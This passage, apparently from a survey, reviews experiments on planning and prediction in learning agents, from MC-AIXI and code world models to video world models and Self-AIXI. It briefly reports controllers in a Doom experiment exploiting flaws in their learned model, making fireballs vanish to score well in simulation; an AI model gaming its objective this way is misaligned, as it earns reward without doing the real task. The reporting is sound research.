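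Hamrick and colleagues then let trained agents search with the real simulator instead of the learned model. Across environments, this raised the score by a median of only about 2 percentage points above the baseline. In Ms. Pacman, however, the score more than doubled with 625 simulations per move. But the simulator contains information the player can't see, such as when the ghosts will become dangerous again, so some of that gain isn't due to better planning.

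Planning with a perfect simulator could even make the agent worse. Replacing Monte Carlo tree search with breadth-first search, which tries all actions regardless of the probability the policy gives them, greatly reduced performance. In Sokoban, trying each of the five possible actions and choosing the one with the highest estimated value was much worse than following the policy without any search. This was probably because the network's value estimates were least accurate for actions the agent rarely took, even though the simulator correctly predicted where those actions led.

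This is the same on-policy problem, but it affects values instead of predictions. An agent can have an exact model of every action and still have learned values only for the situations its policy usually reaches. It could correct the values by searching further, but value estimates are meant to make that extra search unnecessary.

The same weakness appeared when agents trained on a few mazes in a small version of Pacman had to play in new ones. Planning with the real simulator helped somewhat, but scores leveled off well below those of agents trained directly on the new mazes, and fell again at 3,125 simulations per move. Hamrick and colleagues conclude that search in difficult environments is ineffective without a strong value function or policy to guide it. Their experiments covered single tasks, mostly without chance events or hidden information. They also suggest that many popular test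 environments may not require sophisticated planning.

### Language models that write the rules as a program

A language model can know the rules of a game without using them well. *Code World Models for General Game Playing* (Lehrach, Hennes et al., 2025) separated knowing the rules from using them by having Gemini 2.5 Pro play in two ways. In the first, the model received the rules and five example games and chose each move itself, with time to reason. In the second, it used the same information to write a Python program of the rules, and Monte Carlo tree search chose the moves by running 1,000 simulations in that program.

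In the five games without hidden information, the programs reproduced every test transition in four games and 99.93% of them in backgammon. Search using the written program also played about as well as search using the true rules. In Connect Four, it won 69% of its games against the latter when it moved first and 28% when it moved second. The two ways of using Gemini therefore differed almost entirely in how they chose moves.

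| Game | Wins for search in 200 games | Draws | Wins by forfeit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backgammon | 200 | 0 | 200 |
| Generalised chess | 200 | 0 | 189 |
| Connect Four | 200 | 0 | 3 |
| Generalised tic-tac-toe | 182 | 1 | 0 |
| Tic-tac-toe | 5 | 195 | 0 |

A player forfeited if it failed to give a legal move in time, and the arena did not list the legal moves. The results for backgammon and generalised chess therefore mostly show that Gemini broke rules it could write down correctly, and show little about its strategy. Connect Four is better evidence, since search won 197 of the 200 games in actual play. In generalised tic-tac-toe, a game the researchers invented, search also used an evaluation function that Gemini had written. Ordinary tic-tac-toe is simple enough that direct play nearly always reached a draw.

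Models stronger than Gemini 2.5 Pro, which dates from 2025, may choose better moves directly, but the gap was still large in a later experiment with OpenAI's GPT-5 series. In *When a Verified World Model Still Loses*, Aguilar Martín (2026) reports that search in a program written by the language model beat the same model's own moves by 29 games to 1 in Connect Four. *Distilling Game Code World Model Generation into Lightweight Large Language Models* (2026) points out that a planner can use such a program without further training, provided that the program's rules are correct.

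Lehrach and colleagues also tried to do the planning in advance. They trained a small neural network for 10 million steps inside the written program, then had it play against an agent that searched using the same program. The network lost all 200 games of Connect Four and won only 4 of 200 games of backgammon. It had trained against an opponent that moved at random, so it had little chance to learn how to answer good moves. The chess transformer shows that a better teacher and far more data can produce a much stronger player.

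These comparisons depend on the written rules being correct, which is difficult to check. Aguilar Martín removed one rule from a small board game, a tie-break that decides the winner by material when the game reaches its length limit. The rule decides only 2.5% of random games but about half of the games between competent planners. A program without it can pass a test on random games with a perfect score. The probability that $N$ random games never trigger the rule is

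$$(1-0.025)^N$$

or 88% for 5 games and 8% for 100. A planner using the incomplete program scored 40.4% against one with the true rules, where two equal players scored 49.5%. The program was right about more than 98% of the positions that the planner visited, but the errors affected who won.

Testing the model on competent play can reveal such errors much sooner. Aguilar Martín designed a game with hidden information for this purpose. A program with a faulty rule for inferring the hidden information passed all 8,156 checks from 2,000 random games, then lost every game it played. Replacing one of the random games with a game played by a competent planner exposed the fault. Lehrach and colleagues included games played by tree search in their tests, so their near-perfect accuracy is stronger evidence than a perfect score on random games would have been.

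## Experiments in which the agent learns its model

An agent that learns its model can fail because it has too little data, has a wrong model or searches too little. These problems interact, because planners tend to exploit a model's errors. Experiments with learned models range from a compression algorithm that plays tiny games to video generators that guide robots. The models often help, but the model that predicts best doesn't always help most.

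### A compressor joined to a tree search

The most direct test of Hutter's theory is MC-AIXI, the agent in *A Monte Carlo AIXI Approximation*. It replaces each of AIXI's two parts with an algorithm a computer can run. Context-tree weighting, a compression algorithm, replaces the mixture over all programs, and Monte Carlo tree search replaces expectimax.

Context-tree weighting predicts a string of bits one at a time. Each of its models is a tree of rules about the most recent bits. One tree, for example, gives the next bit a probability of 0.1 of being 1 if the last bit was 1, 0.3 if the last two bits were 10, and 0.5 if they were 00. The algorithm learns these probabilities by counting. If a context has led to $a$ zeros and $b$ ones so far, the probability of another 1 is

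$$\frac{b+\frac12}{a+b+1}$$

so three ones and no zeros give 0.875.

The algorithm averages over all trees up to a maximum depth. As in the universal prior, simpler models count for more: a tree whose shape takes $\Gamma$ bits to describe has a weight of $2^{-\Gamma}$. Even with contexts of at most six bits there are about 210 billion trees, but a shortcut gives the exact average without listing them. For each context $n$, the algorithm calculates

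$$P_n=\tfrac12\,C_n+\tfrac12\,P_{n0}\,P_{n1}$$

where $C_n$ is the probability that simple counting gives to all the bits seen after that context. $P_{n0}$ and $P_{n1}$ are the same quantity as $P_n$ for the two contexts that reach one bit further back. The first term covers trees that stop at this context, and the second covers trees that split it further. The work for each new bit grows only in proportion to the maximum depth, which was between 32 and 96 bits in the experiments.

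MC-AIXI writes each percept as a string of bits and predicts the bits one at a time. It uses actions as context for these predictions but doesn't predict the actions themselves. The tree search draws possible percepts from this model. Unlike AlphaGo Zero, MC-AIXI has no network to evaluate situations at the edge of the tree, so it continues each simulation with random actions up to its planning horizon of 2 to 12 steps.

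The test games were small, but most hid information from the agent. In Tiger, a tiger is behind one of two doors and gold is behind the other. The agent loses 100 points if it opens the tiger's door and gains 10 if it finds the gold. It can also listen for the tiger, which loses it 1 point and tells it the correct door 85% of the time. In Extended Tiger, the agent starts on a chair. It can hear the tiger only while sitting, but has to stand up to open a door. The agent first collected data with a partly random policy, and then played 5,000 steps without exploring. The table lists the resources it needed to come close to the best possible reward. The last two columns compare its reward per step with that of a simpler planner, which used the same model and the same number of simulations but chose every action after the first at random.

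| Game | Steps of experience | Simulations per action | Seconds per action | Reward with tree search | Reward with simpler planner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-dimensional maze | 5,000 | 250 | 0.1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Cheese maze | 2,500 | 500 | 0.5 | 1.28 | 1.25 |
| Tiger | 25,000 | 25,000 | 10.6 | 1.12 | 1.11 |
| Extended Tiger | 50,000 | 25,000 | 12.6 | 3.97 | −0.97 |
| 4×4 grid | 25,000 | 500 | 0.3 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
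| Tic-tac-toe | 500,000 | 2,500 | 4.1 | 0.60 | 0.59 |
| Biased rock-paper-scissors | 10,000 | 5,000 | 2.5 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| Kuhn poker | 5,000,000 | 250 | 0.1 | 0.06 | 0.06 |

In six of the eight games, the simpler planner did about as well as the tree search. Once the agent had a good model of these games, choosing an action was nearly routine, much as the Hutter Prize FAQ suggests. The simpler planner did worse in Extended Tiger, where the agent has to listen several times, stand up and then open the right door. An agent that acts at random after standing up will often open the wrong door, so the simpler planner undervalues standing up. It earned −0.97 per step, about what an agent gets by listening forever.

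MC-AIXI needed five million steps to learn to play Kuhn poker well, even though the game has a deck of only three cards. The agent also played a version of Pacman with about $10^{60}$ states, in which it saw only the nearby walls and whatever was in its line of sight. Over 250,000 steps it learned to avoid walls, find food and run from ghosts, but not to chase the ghosts after eating a power pill. Its reward increased with more experience and with more simulations per action.

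*A Monte Carlo AIXI Approximation* names two main limitations. Context trees can't realistically learn to predict camera images or sound. Calculating when exploration is worthwhile, as AIXI does, takes too much computation except over very short planning horizons, so MC-AIXI needed random exploration as well. The experiments therefore support AIXI's combination of learning and planning, but they don't test how well AIXI itself would explore.

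### Ideal agents in a small maze

AIXIjs, which Aslanides (2016) introduced in *AIXIJS*, is a program that runs AIXI and several competing agents in a web browser. Experiments with it mainly concerned exploration, and *Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* reports later results. In the standard test, an agent searches a 10×10 maze, similar to the one Aslanides and Everitt used, for a single hidden dispenser that gives a reward three quarters of the time. The planner searches six steps ahead and runs 600 simulations per action.

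In the simplest version, the agent knows everything except the dispenser's location, so it has one model for each of the 100 tiles. A Bayesian agent that maximised expected reward, as AIXI does, found the dispenser much more reliably than Thompson sampling. In Aslanides's tests, Thompson sampling didn't find the dispenser within the first 50 steps in any of 50 runs. Each model it draws puts the dispenser on one tile, and if that tile is more than six steps away, it is beyond the planning horizon and the agent achieves nothing useful. The gap narrowed when both agents could look ten steps ahead and had 100 milliseconds per action, because Thompson sampling plans with only one model at a time and can run more simulations. These results are consistent with the theorem that, of the two, only Thompson sampling is asymptotically optimal in general, because the theorem is about the long run and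 assumes perfect planning.

Knowledge-seeking agents, which are rewarded for learning instead of scoring points, behaved as theory predicts. An agent that sought information gain had explored more than 90% of the maze by step 440, and ignored the dispenser after finding it. Agents that sought improbable percepts stopped at a tile that produced random noise.

Another agent always acted on the simplest model that its data had not ruled out. All 100 models have equally long programs, so the experimenters treated a dispenser near the starting point as simpler than one further away. When the dispenser gave a reward every time, this agent checked the tiles in order and did better than a Bayesian agent that considered all tiles equally likely to hold the dispenser. The agent failed when the dispenser gave a reward only some of the time. This is probably because unrewarded visits can never completely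 rule out a dispenser that gives rewards at random, so the agent has no reason to try the next tile.

Faster learning can also lead to worse actions. The Bayesian agent did worse when the dispenser gave a reward every time, even though a single visit was then enough to tell whether a tile had the dispenser. The agent quickly ruled out the tiles around it, and the remaining candidates were often beyond its six-step planning horizon. Aslanides also tested an agent that was given the true model from the start, and with a very low search budget it never found the dispenser.

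The two sets of experiments both compared the agent that knew the layout with one that had to learn it, but they gave opposite results on whether prior knowledge helps. Aslanides found that the less informed agent received less reward, because it kept exploring after it had found the dispenser. In *Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, the less informed agent received more reward, because it was less likely to get stuck before finding the dispenser. Both effects are plausible, and which one is larger seems to depend on details of the set-up.

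### A controller that learns to use the model

MC-AIXI and the AIXIjs agents plan by simulating possible futures step by step. Schmidhuber (2015) argues in *On Learning to Think* that this is inefficient because planning this way can't skip irrelevant details, as people do when they plan a journey. He proposes an agent made of two neural networks. A large network, the model, learns to compress the agent's entire history, and the compressed length includes the length of the model itself. A much smaller network, the controller, learns to get reward. It can send signals into the model and read the response, and it learns from experience which signals are useful.

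The argument for this design is that using the model can shorten the program the controller has to find. A search that tries programs in order of length takes about twice as long for each additional bit. If a good controller needs a 60-bit program when it starts from nothing, but only 20 bits when it can use parts of the model, the search is about a trillion times faster. For example, a model that has learned to compress videos of people putting toys in boxes probably contains patterns that would help a robot do the same. If the model contains nothing useful, the controller can learn to ignore it. Even when the model is useful, compression doesn't supply the remaining 20 bits, which the controller has to find by trial and error.

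Ha and Schmidhuber (2018), in *Recurrent World Models Facilitate Policy Evolution*, tested a simpler version of the idea. One network compressed each video frame into a short list of numbers, and a second learned to predict the next list from the history and the action. Both learned from 10,000 runs of a random policy, without information about rewards. A single-layer controller, which had only 867 adjustable numbers in a car-racing game, turned the networks' outputs into an action. With both networks, the controller scored 906 on average, above the 900 needed to count the game as solved. With the frame compressor alone, it scored 632. The controller didn't simulate futures during the race, since the predictor's internal state already contained enough information about what was likely to happen next.

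In a second experiment, the controller learned entirely inside the model. The game was a scene from Doom in which monsters throw fireballs at the player. The score was the number of time steps the player survived, up to 2,100. Ha and Schmidhuber varied the temperature, which controls how random the model's simulated futures are. At a temperature of 1, the model uses the probabilities it has learned. Lower values make the most likely outcomes even more likely, and higher values add randomness.

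| Temperature | Score inside the model | Score in the real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 | 196 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 |
| 1.30 | 732 | 753 |

At the lowest temperature, the controller survived almost to the limit inside the model but did slightly worse in the real game than a random policy, which scored 210. In early tests, Ha and Schmidhuber saw controllers move in ways that stopped the simulated monsters from ever firing or made fireballs vanish as they formed. This is the model exploitation that theory predicts. The controller had an unusually good opportunity to find such flaws because it could read the model's internal state.

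Adding noise made these tricks unreliable, so the controller had to learn to dodge. It did best with the noise set to 1.15, which makes the simulated game less predictable than the data suggested. Although the model also got the number of monsters wrong, the controller comfortably passed the 750 steps required to solve the task. Too much noise lowered the score again. Choosing the amount of noise by the scores inside the model would have led to the worst settings, so finding the right amount requires some tests in the real game.

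Danijar Hafner, Wilson Yan and Timothy Lillicrap presented a much larger agent of this kind, Dreamer 4, in 2025. It learned to obtain diamonds in the video game Minecraft, which takes more than 20,000 mouse and keyboard actions, by practising only inside its learned model of the game. Its training data were about 2,500 hours of recorded human play. Recordings of a random policy would hardly ever include the mining of a diamond, so the agent relied on exploration that the human players had already done. Dreamer 4 still obtained a diamond in fewer than one in a hundred attempts.

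### Better prediction without better control

In most of these agents, the model learns to predict and a separate part learns or searches for reward. In *Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, Lambert, Amos and colleagues (2020) pointed out that better predictions don't necessarily lead to more reward. In their experiments, the probability a model gave to the next observation did not always correlate with how well an agent performed using that model. As a first remedy, they gave some data more weight during training. According to *Efficient Adaptation of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Sudden Environmental Change* (2025), the mismatch is often acceptable when an agent has a single task, but becomes critical when the environment changes.

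The same question now arises for video generators, which can produce realistic footage of what a robot would see after a given action. Researchers can judge a generator by its footage alone or in a closed loop, where an agent uses it to choose actions, carries them out and observes the results. *World Model for Robot Learning* (2026) explains that the closed-loop test is harder because small errors can accumulate when an agent repeatedly acts on predicted futures.

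*World-in-World* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) tests many world models in a closed loop. A base policy suggests several plans, the world model generates a video of what would happen under each, and a scoring program picks the best plan. The agent then acts, observes the result and repeats the process. The four tasks were recognising partly hidden objects, finding the place where a photograph was taken, answering questions about a building, and moving objects with a robot arm. The table gives success rates for the first two. The vision-language model in the table is a general model that takes images and text as input.

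| Base policy | World model | Parameters | Recognising objects | Finding the place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple rules | None | – | 39.0% | 2.1% |
| Simple rules | SVD, with extra training | 1.5 billion | 60.6% | 20.8% |
| Simple rules | Wan2.1, with extra training | 14 billion | 63.0% | 22.9% |
| Vision-language model | None | – | 50.3% | 35.4% |
| Vision-language model | SVD | 1.5 billion | 57.7% | 40.3% |
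| Vision-language model | Hunyuan | 13 billion | 57.7% | 36.1% |

Every world model in the table improved on the policy it assisted, but model size mattered little. Hunyuan has almost nine times as many parameters as SVD and did no better. The two differed by only six of 144 attempts in the navigation task, too few to show that SVD is better. Zhang and colleagues found that visual quality did not guarantee success, and that it mattered more whether the generated video followed the proposed action. Further training on examples of actions and their results helped more than switching to a better video generator. Giving the planner more computation also substantially improved performance.

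Shang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *WorldArena*, reached a similar conclusion after testing 14 models with a two-armed robot in a simulator. They rated the models' videos on 16 measures, and separately tested whether each model could produce useful training data, predict how often a robot policy would succeed, and plan actions. Models that generated videos of high visual quality did not necessarily do well at these tasks. *From Generation to Simulation* (2026) describes a related test called RoboWM-Bench, which extracts a robot's movements from a generated video and checks whether they work when carried out.

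Some models predict success well. *ProWorld* (2026) compared the success rates of robot policies inside three world models with their real success rates, for 12 combinations of a policy and a task. The correlation was 0.95 for ProWorld's own model, 0.67 for Cosmos 3 Nano and 0.33 for Ctrl-World. Part of the improvement came from training on failed attempts. For a policy that always fails in reality, the line of best fit gave a success rate inside the model of 18% without this training and 11% with it. A model trained mostly on successes has little data on how actions fail, so a planner can easily find plans that succeed only in the model. With only 12 combinations, the exact correlation is uncertain, but the gap between ProWorld and Ctrl-World is large.

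### Transitions the agent has never seen

A useful model has to be right about actions that are missing from its data. In *Do World Models Learn Global Understanding?*, Detkov and Thomson (2026) tested this with artificial worlds in which the missing facts follow logically from the others. One of these worlds has 1,024 states, and the actions "left" and "right" undo each other. If going left from state 2 leads to state 1, going right from state 1 must lead back to state 2. Detkov and Thomson withheld a tenth of one action's transitions from training and tested whether the network could predict them.

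The experiment compared two ways of training on the same two-step paths. In next-state training, the usual method, the network is given the state after the first action before it predicts the state after the second. In compositional training, it isn't given that middle state and must predict where the two actions lead together. Networks trained either way learned to predict the transitions in their data. On the withheld transitions, compositional training averaged 96% accuracy across three kinds of rule, while next-state training stayed below 1%. Larger networks, larger worlds and longer training did not help next-state training. Many of the wrong answers from networks trained this way were the state that the other action would have led to.

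The difference comes from how the network represents a state. With next-state training, it can represent "the state reached by going left from 2" and "state 1 as a starting point" in unrelated ways, because it never has to continue from its own calculated result. Compositional training makes the network more likely to use the same representation for both. A rule such as "right undoes left" can then apply to every state, including those where the network was trained on only one of the two actions.

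This is strong evidence that a network can predict its experience almost perfectly and still be wrong about actions it has not tried, but weaker evidence against compression as a principle. Listing the known transitions of the second action separately takes more than 8,000 bits, while the rule that each action undoes the other takes very few. An ideal compressor that also counted the length of its model would discover the rule and predict the missing transitions. Ordinary training optimises only prediction accuracy, and a network that memorises both actions predicts its experience as accurately as one that learns the rule.

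The missing rule had large effects on control. Detkov and Thomson gave agents goals at most four steps away, chosen so that every shortest route used a withheld transition. The agents scored 1 for reaching a goal by a shortest route, less for a detour and 0 for failing. When they planned by searching the model, the average score in the world with left and right was 0.97 after compositional training and 0.05 after next-state training. In a model of a scanned home, agents with next-state models failed to reach 40% of the goals. Agents that used only the transitions in their data failed to reach 4%, so the wrong predictions did more harm than having no predictions.

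Learning a policy in advance didn't avoid the problem. Compositional training raised the average score by 0.48 when agents practised inside the model. A policy that learned only from examples, using the model's representation of each state, scored 0.75 with compositional models and 0.23 with next-state models. The examples contained no withheld transitions, so the policy's knowledge of those transitions must have come from the representation.

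Compositional training also has limits. In a world where some withheld transitions could be inferred only from other withheld ones, its accuracy fell from 95% for one step of inference to 49% for two, 15% for three and 5% for four. Training on longer paths improved these figures. Neither method learned rules such as "repeating this action four times leads back to the start". An ordinary agent would have this problem less often than in these experiments, because the goals were chosen to require withheld transitions.

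### How much search a learned model needs

When a robot's movements are continuous, a planner can't check every possible sequence of actions, so it has to sample some and stop. *How Much Planning Is Enough?* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured how early it can stop. The study tested five existing world-model planners on up to four simulated tasks each, such as pushing a T-shaped block into place, for 16 combinations in all. A typical planner samples and refines action sequences as the robot-arm planner does, but with 300 sequences per round. At full length, it runs 30 rounds, or 9,000 sequences, before each decision.

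For each combination, Li and colleagues tested small budgets first and compared them with the full budget on the same practice episodes. They accepted a budget once there was at least a 95% probability that it lowered the success rate by no more than two percentage points, then tested it on 100 new episodes. The accepted budgets averaged 30% of the full budget, and in 14 of the 16 combinations the success rate was at most two points lower than with the full budget. The largest drop was from 95% to 89%. With 100 episodes, a difference of two or three points could easily be due to chance.

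The required budget varied greatly and was hard to guess from the task alone. For Reacher, in which a jointed arm has to reach a target, two planners needed 80% of the full budget and a third, INTACT, needed 3.3%. INTACT starts from the suggestions of a trained policy instead of from random sequences, so it had in effect done much of its planning during training.

The smaller budgets often led to different actions. In the block-pushing task, INTACT succeeded in 96% of practice episodes whether it used 2,400 or 9,000 sequences, but it moved the block along different paths. Many tasks have more than one good solution, so an agent can succeed without finding the action its model ranks highest. Li and colleagues counted only success or failure. If the reward had also depended on speed or energy, the extra search might have made a difference.

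Searching more can also make the result worse. On Reacher, INTACT succeeded in all of the new episodes with 300 sequences, but in 85% of them with 9,000. Li and colleagues did not establish why. It is possibly because a longer search moves further from the trained policy's suggestions, towards actions that look good only because the model is wrong about them.

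## Agents that act by prediction alone

The strongest argument that an agent needs no separate planner is that good actions also follow patterns, which a predictor can learn. A universal mixture gives weight to every computable rule, including the rule "do what a good planner would do here". After seeing enough good actions, an ideal predictor would predict them with a limited number of errors, and the agent could take the predicted actions. The chess transformer that learned from Stockfish's evaluations works roughly like this. The argument does not cover where the good actions come from or what does the computation needed to find them.

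### An agent that predicts itself

Catt, Grau Moya and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Predictive Universal AI*, describe an agent that produces its own examples. Self-AIXI has the same mixture $\xi$ over environments as AIXI, and a second mixture $\zeta$ over policies. The second mixture predicts the agent's next action from the actions it has taken so far. For each available action, Self-AIXI calculates the value of taking that action now and then behaving as $\zeta$ predicts, and it takes the action with the highest value:

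$$\pi_S(h_{<t})=\arg\max_{a}\,Q^{\zeta}_{\xi}(h_{<t},a)$$

Self-AIXI keeps only the first maximum in AIXI's formula and replaces each later one with an average over the actions that $\zeta$ predicts:

$$\max_{a_t}\sum_{e_t}\;\sum_{a_{t+1}}\zeta(a_{t+1}\mid h_{<t+1})\sum_{e_{t+1}}\cdots$$

A practical version can estimate each action's average value by sampling futures, which takes far less computation than expectimax. With 4 actions, 10 percepts and 10 steps, expectimax must evaluate about $10^{16}$ possible futures. If values lie between 0 and 1, sampling 10,000 futures per action gives each average a standard error of at most 0.005, so 40,000 futures in total are usually enough to tell clearly different actions apart. The ideal version is still incomputable because it depends on two mixtures that are themselves incomputable.

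The agent chooses an action that, by its own estimates, is at least as good as its predicted behaviour. This action becomes part of the history, so $\zeta$ learns to predict the improvement, and the next maximising step improves on a better prediction. Without the maximising step, the agent would act only as $\zeta$ predicted, so it would learn to imitate its own past behaviour and have no reason to improve it.

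Catt and colleagues prove that Self-AIXI's expected value converges to AIXI's. They make the usual assumption that the true environment is in the mixture, and two more assumptions about the agent's model of itself. One is that Self-AIXI's own policy is among the policies in $\zeta$. The policy depends on $\zeta$, so adding it to $\zeta$ changes the policy, and the new policy may not be in $\zeta$ either.

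*Self-Predictive Universal AI* left this problem open. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) solves it with a reflective oracle, a hypothetical device that answers questions about the output of programs, including programs that can consult the same oracle. Such a program could ask the oracle about its own output and then output the opposite. *Embedded Agency* (2019) explains that a reflective oracle avoids this contradiction by answering at random when a definite answer would be paradoxical. Some reflective oracles are limit computable, as Solomonoff's predictions are.

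The other assumption, which Catt and colleagues call being "sensible off-policy", concerns situations the agent doesn't enter. A room with two doors shows why the proof depends on it. The left door gives a reward of 0.2 and leads back to the room. The right door gives no reward and leads to a corridor with a red door and a blue door, which both lead back to the room. The red door gives a reward of 1 and the blue door gives nothing. If each step's reward counts 0.9 times as much as the previous step's, always going left has a value of 2, while always going right and then through the red door has a value of 4.74.

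Suppose Self-AIXI knows all this but has always gone left. Two policies in $\zeta$ fit its history equally well. They differ only in the corridor, where one takes the red door and has a weight of 0.3, and the other takes the blue door and has a weight of 0.7. The value of going right this time is then

$$0.9\times(0.3+0.9\times 2)=1.89$$

which is less than 2, so the agent goes left again. In the corridor it would in fact take the red door, because it would maximise there too. But it never enters the corridor, so it never learns this about itself. Its model of the environment is perfect and it predicts its own actions in the room perfectly, yet it gets less than half the available value forever. An agent that searched two steps ahead with a maximum at each step would go right immediately.

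The assumption rules out such cases. Roughly, it requires that the predicted behaviour not fall much further short of the best possible value after an untried action than after the agent's usual action. With this discount, the ratio of the two shortfalls must be below 1.11, and in the example it is 1.16. Catt and colleagues conjecture that the assumption holds except in some exotic classes of environments. But *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth* calls it "slightly unnatural" and notes that nobody has shown it to hold for any combination of policies and environments.

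Even if both assumptions hold, Self-AIXI converges only to AIXI, so a dogmatic prior can mislead it just as it can mislead AIXI. Hayashi and Takahashi (2025), in *Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment*, point out that a practical version would still need a way to ensure enough exploration. They suggest adding a reward for reaching situations where the agent has more control over what happens next.

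Catt and colleagues also ran a small experiment with MC-AIXI, which continues its simulations with random actions. A modified agent used a second context-tree model to predict its own actions and continued its simulations with those instead. Each agent played each game once for 10,000 steps, with 500 simulations per action.

| Game | Reward with random continuations | Reward with self-prediction |
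|---|---|---|
| Cheese maze | −1.0 | 1.08 |
| Tiger | −0.29 | 0.50 |
| 4×4 grid | 0.0 | 0.24 |

These are averages per step over the last 2,000 steps. In two easier games, the agents did about equally well. A single run per game is weak evidence. Both agents still used tree search, so the experiment suggests that self-prediction makes search more efficient but doesn't test whether it can replace search.

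### Values without simulated futures

An agent can also get values directly from a compressor. Veness, Bellemare and colleagues (2015), in *Compress and Control*, sort the agent's past experience by the action it took and the return that followed, meaning the total reward over a fixed number of steps. They train a separate compressor on the states in each group. To evaluate an action in a new state $s$, the agent checks how well each group's compressor encodes $s$ and applies Bayes' rule:

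$$P(z\mid s,a)=\frac{P(s\mid z,a)\,P(z\mid a)}{\sum_{z'}P(s\mid z',a)\,P(z'\mid a)}$$

where $z$ is the return. The value of the action is the average return under these probabilities.

For example, suppose that moving up in a video game has led to a return of +1 in 30% of past cases and −1 in the other 70%. The compressor trained on screens that preceded +1 encodes the current screen in 100 bits, and the one trained on screens that preceded −1 encodes it in 102. The two-bit difference means the screen is four times as probable under the first compressor's model, so the odds of +1 are $0.3\times4$ to $0.7$, which is a probability of 63%. The agent can therefore estimate the value of moving up as 0.26 without simulating any future screens.

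Veness and colleagues tested this on Pong, a table-tennis game for the Atari 2600 in which scores range from −21 to 21. The agent usually took the action with the highest estimated value and sometimes a random one. It averaged −0.09 points after two million steps with Lempel–Ziv, a general-purpose compression algorithm that looks for repeated strings, which made it about as good as the computer opponent. It averaged 3.29 with a model that counted patterns in small patches of the screen, and −17.87 with one based on logistic regression. With SkipCTS, a more advanced relative of context-tree weighting, the agent played almost perfectly.

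A model such as SkipCTS is conventionally used to simulate futures for a tree search. The best agent that used SkipCTS this way never scored above −14 in Pong, and was no better than random play in Freeway and Q\*bert. The agent that estimated values directly did much better in all three games with orders of magnitude less computation. These results are good evidence that an imperfect predictor can be more useful without a planner than with one. Small errors in a simulation build up from step to step, but an agent that predicts the return directly makes only one prediction.

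The method still chooses the action with the highest value and relies on random exploration. Its values are also on-policy, and the proof that they converge covers only a fixed policy, while an improving agent's policy keeps changing. Irrelevant details can also cause errors. Both compressors in the example use most of their bits on the same background, which cancels out only if they encode it equally well. A three-bit error in either one changes the odds by a factor of eight.

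### Acting by imitation

*Universal Artificial Intelligence as Imitation* (Ortega, 2026) removes the maximising step. Its agent has a universal mixture over programs that generate whole histories, so every program predicts both actions and observations. To act, the agent samples the next action from the mixture. This is equivalent to drawing one program at random according to its current weight and doing what that program would do next. Reward is an ordinary observation, which the agent may ignore.

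The agent updates its weights only on observations, because its own actions are not evidence about the world. Suppose a prize is equally likely to be behind the left or the right door, and the agent has learned from recordings of people who knew where it was and went to the correct door 90% of the time. Its mixture contains two programs, each with a weight of one half. One describes a world with the prize on the left and a person who usually goes left, and the other describes the reverse. The agent samples an action and walks to the left door.

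If it treats this action as evidence, Bayes' rule gives

$$P(\text{prize on the left}\mid\text{went left})=\frac{0.5\times0.9}{0.5\times0.9+0.5\times0.1}=0.9$$

But the agent chose left effectively at random, so the correct probability is still 0.5. Suppose that opening the correct door wins 1 point and opening the wrong one loses 1, while checking first loses 0.3 points but guarantees a win. The mistaken agent expects 0.8 points from opening the door immediately and 0.7 from checking first, so it prefers not to check. Opening the door immediately actually earns 0 points on average. Seeing somebody else walk to the left door would have been evidence, because that person knew something the agent did not.

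Ortega's main theorem applies when the world sometimes shows the agent what should come next and sometimes leaves the agent to supply it. For example, the agent might see a series of questions. After each one, a coin toss decides whether the world writes the answer or the agent has to. The agent must not be able to tell in advance which will happen, and the toss must not depend on the answer. Let $\rho$ be the probability that the agent has to answer, and $w(\mu)$ the prior weight of the program that describes the world. If there is one correct continuation each time, the expected number of times the agent departs from it is at most

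$$\frac{\rho}{1-\rho}\,\ln\frac{1}{w(\mu)}$$

For a program of 1,000 bits, the bound is 693 departures in an endless series of questions if the agent answers half of them, and 6,238 if it answers nine out of ten. The bound grows because an agent that answers more of the questions sees fewer answers to learn from.

The theorem guarantees that the agent's output will be close to what the world would have produced, so the agent's behaviour is the best only if the demonstrated behaviour was. If the demonstrator always takes a door worth 0.5 and ignores one worth 1, the agent learns to do the same. Ortega states that his results guarantee neither the highest reward nor safety. The guarantee can also fail if the demonstrations include answers only to easy questions, because the agent then has no evidence about the hard ones.

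Ortega's framework does allow the world to provide examples of planning. The questions could describe decision problems and the answers could give their optimal policies, so the agent would learn to write optimal policies for new problems. For the 64-bit lock, after enough examples of printed hashes and the keys that open them, the universal mixture would give high weight to a short program that tries every key, and the agent would then predict the correct key for a new lock. An ideal predictor can therefore open the lock without a separate planner, but only because computing the prediction includes the search. A predictor with limited computing power would still have to find a shortcut or spend centuries searching.

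### An agent that is part of its world

In *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, an agent has one mixture over "universes", each of which describes the agent and its environment together. The agent updates its beliefs on its own actions as well as on its percepts, because an action can be evidence about other agents that think the same way.

The paper illustrates this with a prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy of the agent. If both cooperate, each gets 2, and if both defect, each gets 1. If only one defects, it gets 3 and the other gets 0. An agent that treats the copy's choice as fixed always expects 1 more from defecting. An agent that takes its own choice as evidence of the copy's choice expects 2 from cooperating and 1 from defecting. By the same calculation, cooperating has the higher expected payoff whenever the other player is more than 75% likely to make the same choice.

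This seems to conflict with Ortega's rule, but the prize example fails partly because its mixture is too narrow. Both of its programs describe a person who knows where the prize is. If the mixture contained a universe in which the agent guesses, the agent would assign that universe more probability over repeated rounds, because a guess is wrong half the time. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* proves that the agent's predictions of its own future converge to the truth if the mixture contains the true universe, including the agent itself. The error can still do harm before the agent has enough data.

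Like Self-AIXI, the simplest of these agents takes the action with the highest predicted value, assuming that it will then behave as its self-model predicts. Another version searches $k$ steps ahead. Its self-model learns to predict the results of this search, so later searches build on predictions that already include $k$ steps of planning. The agent then in effect plans $2k$ steps ahead, and eventually further. Under additional assumptions, it converges to planning with an infinite horizon. By then, most of the planning is contained in the self-model's predictions, but the agent still chooses the action with the highest predicted value at every step.

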